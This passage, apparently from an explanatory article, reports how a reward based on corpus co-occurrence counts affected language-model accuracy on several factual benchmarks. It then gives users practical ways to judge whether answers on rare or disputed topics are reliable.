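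The researchers first checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. So the method penalises some true statements about rare facts and rewards some false ones about common subjects. The reward for correct final answers partly compensates for this.

Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. For the smallest Llama model, training without the corpus counts raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 36.4% to 40.5%, and adding the counts raised it to 46.8%. On PopQA, the average gain was 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 for the least popular. The method therefore helped with obscure subjects but widened the gap between them and famous ones. The gain on SimpleQA was small in absolute terms, and none of the four models in the main comparison reached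 7%.

The gain on TruthfulQA is a little surprising, because a myth and its denial usually name the same two things and so have the same count. The counts can help when the true answer names something else, as with Ottawa and Toronto. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that frequent pairs can appear in false claims. Their reward for final answers also has the same scoring problem, since it penalizes wrong answers and refusals equally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models attempting more questions.

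### What a user can infer from the subject

A user knows what a question is about but rarely how many documents discuss it. As a rule of thumb, answers are more reliable on topics that many people write about and few dispute, such as how a lens bends light, at the level of a school textbook. Answers about the details of a minor political dispute a century ago are riskier, because few sources cover them and those may disagree.

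The rule is easy to misapply in a long conversation. Someone may begin with a famous subject and ask increasingly narrow questions until few documents bear on the answer. The topic still feels familiar, and the replies may remain just as fluent. Even an answer that addresses the question well may be wrong. In the test of Colombian law, models whose written answers scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness (rank correlation −0.46).

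It is also hard to tell whether a matter is uncontroversial. Most teachers who believe in learning styles would probably call the theory uncontroversial, and the model may have learned it from people who thought the same. Professional experience can also make a term seem more common online than it is. For example, doctors use some hospital abbreviations every day that rarely appear online.

A model can get a question about a famous subject wrong if the question has an unusual detail. For example, it may give the standard answer to the Monty Hall problem when the user has changed the prize. But distrusting answers to rare questions can be too cautious, since the strongest models solve new physics problems whose answers nobody has published.

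A user can check a rare fact, such as a date or a reference, by asking again in a new conversation. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, the user still needs a source, preferably an original document that states the fact. For a popular belief, asking again is less useful than asking neutrally whether the belief is true and what evidence contradicts it. "Is there good evidence that lessons should match learning styles?" is a better question than "How should I match my lessons to learning styles?", because the second presupposes the myth.
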